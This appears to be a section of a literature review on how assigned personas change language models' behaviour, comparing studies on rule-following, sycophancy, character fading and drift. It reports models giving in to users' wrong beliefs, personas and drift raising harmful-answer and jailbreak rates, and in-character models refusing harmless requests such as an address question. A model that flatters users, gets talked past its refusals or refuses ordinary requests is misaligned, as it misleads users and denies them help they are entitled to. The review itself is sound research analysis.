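Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran one of the most carefully matched comparisons in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*. They collected real conversations in which a user gave a chatbot a role and then a task, such as writing code to predict sepsis "as a data scientist". They wrote each request with and without the role, and gave both versions the same one to three rules that a program could check, such as using no commas or writing exactly eight sentences. Eight models answered both versions, and a large Qwen model then played the user until each conversation ended, after at most five turns in total.

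The same Qwen model was the main judge. It marked each response against a checklist of three to seven yes-or-no questions, and the share of questions passed was converted to a score from 1 to 5. The questions came from the version of the request without the role, and the judge used the same questions for responses to both versions.

| Model | Obeyed every extra rule, without role | With role | Expert depth, without role | With role |
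|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 76.9% | 52.4% | 2.56 | 3.55 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 80.3% | 53.4% | 2.84 | 3.76 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 80.3% | 53.2% | 2.93 | 3.91 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 84.5% | 55.6% | 3.24 | 4.20 |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.4% | 58.3% | 3.45 | 3.83 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.9% | 58.0% | 3.26 | 3.25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.4% | 60.1% | 3.28 | 3.80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89.0% | 58.9% | 1.99 | 2.04 |

The role lowered compliance with the extra rules by 17 to 30 percentage points in all eight models. It also produced a statistically significant gain in expert depth in six of them. Llama's small gain could be chance, and Claude's score hardly changed.

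One example shows how assigning a role can interfere with following an instruction. A user asked for a search pattern that would find mentions of a 13th-month salary in German text, and said that the response must contain no commas. Without a role, the model returned only the pattern. When given the role of "analyst", it also introduced the pattern, explained it and pointed out that it had no commas, but the response itself contained four.

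With the role, compliance fell most for rules about the body of the response, including required keywords, forbidden words and length limits. It fell less for rules about titles and section labels. Length does not explain the general result, although the analyst broke the rule by saying more. When Ji and colleagues adjusted for length, the odds ratio for meeting a rule with the role rather than without it moved only from 0.124 to 0.127. A biased judge cannot explain the result either, because a program checked whether responses met the rules.

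There was no control version with a harmless extra phrase in place of the role. Harmless rewording can change many individual answers, but it would be surprising if such rewording lowered obedience this much in all eight models. A bigger limitation is that the roles were short labels in users' requests. Mara has a 400-word description in a system prompt, which could interfere with a customer's instructions more or less than a word like "analyst" does.

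The role also seemed to encourage unsupported specifics, such as statistics and citations with no source. The score for avoiding them fell in six of the eight models, though by no more than 0.12 points. In the Qwen models, whose answers lengthened the most, the effect disappeared after adjustment for length. Ji and colleagues argue that the role causes the problem by making answers longer, which leaves more room for invented details. If so, users still see more invented details, and a developer could reduce the problem by keeping answers short. Much of the Qwen models' gain in expert depth also came with longer answers, since the same adjustment cut it from 0.97 to 0.36 points.

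The measure closest to predictability was task consistency, meaning whether the assistant stuck to claims and decisions it had made earlier in the conversation. The role's measured effect on consistency depended on which model judged the responses. On the same 200 pairs of responses, Qwen and Gemini scored consistency 0.11 and 0.12 points higher with the role, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored it 0.45 and 0.40 points lower. The effect on factual correctness changed sign in the same way. All four judges scored expert depth higher with the role, although Claude's scores rose by only 0.05. Three people also marked 100 pairs without knowing which response had the role. They agreed closely with the main judge on expert depth, but only moderately on consistency.

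The conversations also diverged after the first turn because the simulated user was replying to different answers. The simulated user had information about the role in both versions, so its messages may have contained hints about the role even when the assistant had not been given one.

This study of reliability reports no repeated draws, so it cannot show whether the role made the models less repeatable as well as less obedient.

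Fuller characters seem to reduce performance in a similar way. *Persistent Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) used system prompts to have seven models play eight fictional characters, including HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat. At the start of a conversation, the models followed general instructions less well in character than without a persona. They were also less accurate on a test of exact rules about the form of a response. The gap was smaller in larger models but remained significant even in Gemini 2.5 Flash.

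### Traits that users can exploit

Whether a persona makes an assistant easier to sway depends heavily on the persona. The best evidence of harm is for warm personas. Ibrahim and colleagues (*Nature*, April 2026) trained five models, including GPT-4o, to be warm, then asked the warm and original models questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The warm models' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher. The gap was 11 points when the user also stated a wrong belief, such as "I think the answer is London" when asking for the capital of France.

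Each question also had a version without the stated belief, which served as a matched control. On these versions the warm models made about 7 points more errors, so only about 4 of the 11 points come from their greater tendency to agree with the user.

The warm models were also less invariant. When the user mentioned feeling sad, which doesn't change the correct answer, the gap between warm and original models grew from 7.4 to 11.9 points. Mentions of anger or happiness had no significant effect.

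In the published version, Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations. Warm replies were shorter, averaging 734 characters against 877, but a gap of 7 points remained after they allowed for this. Scores in general knowledge and mathematics barely changed, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points in general knowledge. The judge was GPT-4o, and they compared its labels with human labels on 470 responses.

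The models trained to be cold had error rates between 3 percentage points higher and 13 points lower than the originals'. GPT-4o's cold training was unstable and needed a lower learning rate, which sets how far each training step adjusts the model. This weakens the control slightly, but the other cold models had no such difference, so it is unlikely to explain the overall pattern. When a system prompt rather than training was used to make the models warm, and the question included a wrong belief, accuracy fell by up to 14 points in one Qwen model and 12 in the larger Llama model.

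These results support the pessimistic expectation for warm personas but count against it as a general rule, because cold personas did little or no harm.

It is less clear whether warmth affects refusals. Ibrahim and colleagues found that warm and original models refused harmful requests from AdvBench at similar rates. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, report that warmth training made models easier to jailbreak (trick into giving harmful answers). Both findings could be true, because a model that refuses an open request may still answer a disguised one. To test whether the weakness comes from warmth itself or from how the training data is built, Cheung and Yang also tried data in which a warm assistant calms disagreeable users.

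*Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai, 2026) found that most personas made models less likely to agree with users. The researchers wrote 275 personas, from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators, and gave them to 13 small open models. In each of 4,950 prompts, a user stated an opinion and invited the model to agree. Scores ranged from 0, if the model never agreed, to 1, if it always did. In nine of the models, the average score across personas was lower than the score for a generic assistant. The largest drop was in Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.36 to 0.05.

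In the same nine models, personas with more agreeable descriptions agreed with users more often, with correlations from 0.22 to 0.87. This gives the hopeful expectation some indirect support, since someone who knew how agreeable a persona was could partly predict its behaviour. But the models rated the personas' agreeableness, and human readers might have ranked them differently. In GPT-OSS 20B, the largest model tested, more agreeable personas agreed with users less often, so the pattern may not extend to bigger models.

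One weakness is that the scoring software looked for keywords and set patterns of agreement, so part of the generic assistant's higher score may come from its vocabulary. Shah and colleagues compared the software's labels with manual ones, but a fair test would also need the error rate for each persona. Another limitation is that the prompts were about opinions, so a low score could mean either independence or contrariness. Each model always chose its most probable next token, and the study did not test how it responded to objections.

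A persona's label can also be a poor guide to its behaviour. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) compares two short prompts on exam questions that a model had answered correctly. One prompt described the model as yielding to social pressure and changing its answer when someone disputes it, and raised the flip rate after a challenge from 22.6% to 38.6%. The other described the model as "extremely sycophantic" and always agreeing with the user, but raised the rate by only 0.8 percentage points. The first prompt was selected as the best of 12 candidates, so luck may have slightly inflated its effect.

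The second prompt does not produce an assistant that gives in easily, though most people who read it would expect one. The hopeful expectation depends on people and models drawing the same conclusions from a description, and here they probably would not. The first prompt also tells the model what to do when someone objects, so it is partly a rule. Like the name "Andrew" in SYCON Bench, which made some small models hold an assigned stance for longer, it shows how much a persona's wording can matter.

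### When the description is of the user

Some assistants receive a description of the person they are talking to. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) gave nine models a profile of an invented user, including age, job and personality. A judge compared each reply with one that the same model wrote without the profile. If the profile made no difference, replies written with it would win half the comparisons.

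The profile's effect depended on what the assistant was doing. When the assistant gave personal advice, the reply with the profile accepted the user's view of the problem more readily than the reply without it in only 26.8% of comparisons, so the profile made models more willing to challenge the user. When the assistant judged who was at fault in a dispute, the figure was 50.9%, which is almost no effect. In a debate, the reply with the profile was more open and less confident in 70.4% of comparisons.

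Kelley and Riedl attribute this to the assistant's role, which was adviser in the first two cases and peer in the debate. They may be right, but the questions and measures changed along with the role. The debate measure also counted hedging words such as "might" and "perhaps", which an assistant can use often without giving up its position.

The length control, which replaced the profile with a passage of similar length about Washington, DC, is worth copying. On one Qwen model, the reply with the passage was more open in 46.4% of comparisons when the user agreed with the model and 50.0% when the user disagreed, so extra text alone had no clear effect. A one- or two-sentence profile with only basic facts, such as age and education, raised these figures to 74.3% and 83.5%.

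Kelley and Riedl also had this Qwen model debate a copy of itself for ten rounds. Giving the defender a profile of its opponent did not significantly change how often the defender switched sides, but it switched significantly more often when the opponent also argued from invented personal experience. Some of those switches may have been reasonable, because the invented experience changed the arguments as well as the personal detail, and the defender's instructions allowed it to reconsider if the arguments were compelling.

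None of this tests a persona like Mara's, because the profile describes the customer. Still, a tester should keep any customer profile the same for both configurations, since the profile could change how firm each one is.

### Characters that fade and a default that drifts

*Persistent Personas* provides the most direct evidence on fading. Luz de Araujo and colleagues ran dialogues of more than 100 rounds with each character. Some were interviews about the character's life, and others were series of ordinary requests, such as for a shortbread recipe or a travel plan. They also gave the same questions to the same models without a persona.

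Running a whole dialogue for every test question would have cost too much, so the researchers cut each dialogue at ten evenly spaced points, from no history to the full conversation. They added the test question at each point. The difference between a character's answers at two points shows the effect of the conversation in between.

The characters gradually lost their knowledge, style and consistency, and lost them faster when the user asked for practical help. Their answers to a personality questionnaire moved away from the character's expected traits and towards those of the model without a persona. Their word patterns moved the same way, and by the final round the number of patterns that distinguished them from the model without a persona had fallen by 41%.

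Refusals also changed as the dialogues went on. At the start, the characters were more likely than the plain model both to answer harmful requests and to refuse harmless ones. They gradually refused more harmful requests, until they refused about as many as the plain model. In the interviews, however, they also refused more and more harmless ones. Late in one interview, a model playing the teenager Juno MacGuff declined to give Minnie Mouse's home address, while the plain model explained where she lives.

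This supports the pessimistic expectation that traits fade. Someone relying on Mara's description might predict her first replies well but her fiftieth badly. However, a forecaster who knows the plain assistant could learn to expect Mara to become more like it.

Few customers would see the full effect, since the dialogues were longer than 99.99% of those in a large collection of real chatbot conversations. The characters were comic or villainous figures whose manner often clashes with helpfulness, and a character designed for a help desk might persist longer. The models ran at temperature 0, so the study measures how the typical answer changes, but not how much answers vary between samples. One of the researchers checked 250 of the judge's ratings and agreed with them fairly well (kappa = 0.65).

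The plain assistant can also drift from its default character during a conversation. *The Assistant Axis* measures this drift in three open models. The researchers computed a direction, as they would for a steering vector, from the difference between a model's activations when it behaved normally and when it played 275 roles. They used it only to read the activations, not to change them. A reply's position is how far its average activation lies along this direction. A high value means the model is close to its default character, and a falling value means it is drifting away.

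Other AI models played users in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation. The tested models, which had no system prompt, stayed close to their default when helping with code or writing, but drifted steadily away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. This happened in all three tested models, whichever of three AI models played the user.

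The content of the user's latest message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in the position of the next reply, but only about 10% of the change from the previous reply. Drift therefore seems to depend more on the user's latest message than on the model's previous position, although each message also depends on the conversation so far. Models stayed near the default when users asked practical questions or requested edits, and moved away from it when users made emotional disclosures or demanded that the model reflect on its own nature.

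Drift along this axis is related to changes in behaviour, but is not itself one. In a separate test, the researchers gave a model a role, asked an unrelated question and then made a harmful request. The further the first reply was from the default, the more often the model then gave a harmful answer, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. The role also mattered, as a demon gave more harmful answers than an angel even though the two were about equally far from the default.

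The drift experiment had no persona-rich arm, so it cannot show whether Mara would drift more or less than the plain assistant. But it is evidence that an assistant without an added character can also be unstable. Testers comparing the two configurations over long conversations should measure both at the same turns and on the same subjects, including emotional ones.

### Repeated answers

Direct evidence on repeatability is scarce. In *Stable Personas* (2026), models simulated people with high, moderate or low levels of ADHD symptoms and also answered with no persona, with 50 runs per condition. The persona accounted for 92.3% of the variance in the models' self-reported symptoms, and differences between runs of the same condition accounted for 6.8%.

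This apparently high stability, like the intraclass correlation, depends partly on how much the conditions differed. If they had been half as far apart, with the same noise, the share due to differences between runs would have been about 22%. The figure also combines all the conditions, so it does not show whether the models varied more with a persona or without one.

*Persona Conditioning of Brand Recommendations in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Chat* (2026) makes better use of reruns, as a baseline for judging a persona's effect. It measures the overlap between two lists of recommended brands as the number of brands on both lists divided by the number on either. Reruns of an identical prompt had an overlap of 0.50 to 0.61. Lists for different personas overlapped by only 0.22 to 0.35, so changing the persona affected the recommendations well beyond the usual variation between reruns.

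Lists for the same persona had an overlap of 0.42 to 0.51, slightly below the rerun baseline. The persona lists came from 10 runs and the baseline from 30, and lists based on fewer runs are noisier, so the lower overlap is not good evidence that personas make recommendations less repeatable.

### How the studies compare with a fair test

None of the main comparisons tested whether people could predict what an assistant would do. The evidence for the hopeful expectation is therefore indirect, such as the link between agreeable descriptions and agreement, and the formulas Zhou and colleagues used to predict persona effects. A fair test also needs more than one persona, because even a persona's name or favourite colour can affect accuracy. The table compares the main studies with the requirements for a fair test.

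| Study | Matched arms | Several personas | Repeated draws | Matched controls | Judge checks | Expectation it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | Yes, on the first turn | Yes, but short role labels | None reported | No neutral phrase; adjusted for length | Four model judges and three people | Pessimistic: supports it on conflict with instructions |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Yes | Warm and cold only | Agreement not reported | Same question without the belief; cold training | 470 human labels | Pessimistic: supports it for warmth only |
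| Shah and colleagues | Yes | 275 | No | None for wording or length | Keyword labels compared with manual ones | Pessimistic: mostly against it. Hopeful: indirect support |
| Luz de Araujo and colleagues | Same questions, but histories diverge | Eight fictional characters | No; two question orders | Same test question after shorter histories | 250 ratings by one researcher | Pessimistic: supports it on fading. Hopeful: a description may become less useful |
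| *The Assistant Axis* | No persona arm in the drift test | Default character only | 100 different conversations per subject | Four subjects compared | Drift measured from activations, with no judge | Pessimistic: the default is unstable too |
| Kelley and Riedl | Yes | 500 profiles, all of users | None reported | Neutral text of similar length, on one model | Random order of replies | Neither directly |
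| *Stable Personas* | Yes, with a default condition | Three levels of one trait | 50 runs per condition | Model and prompt wording varied separately | Self-reports alongside observer ratings | Pessimistic: unresolved, because the main figure combines all conditions |
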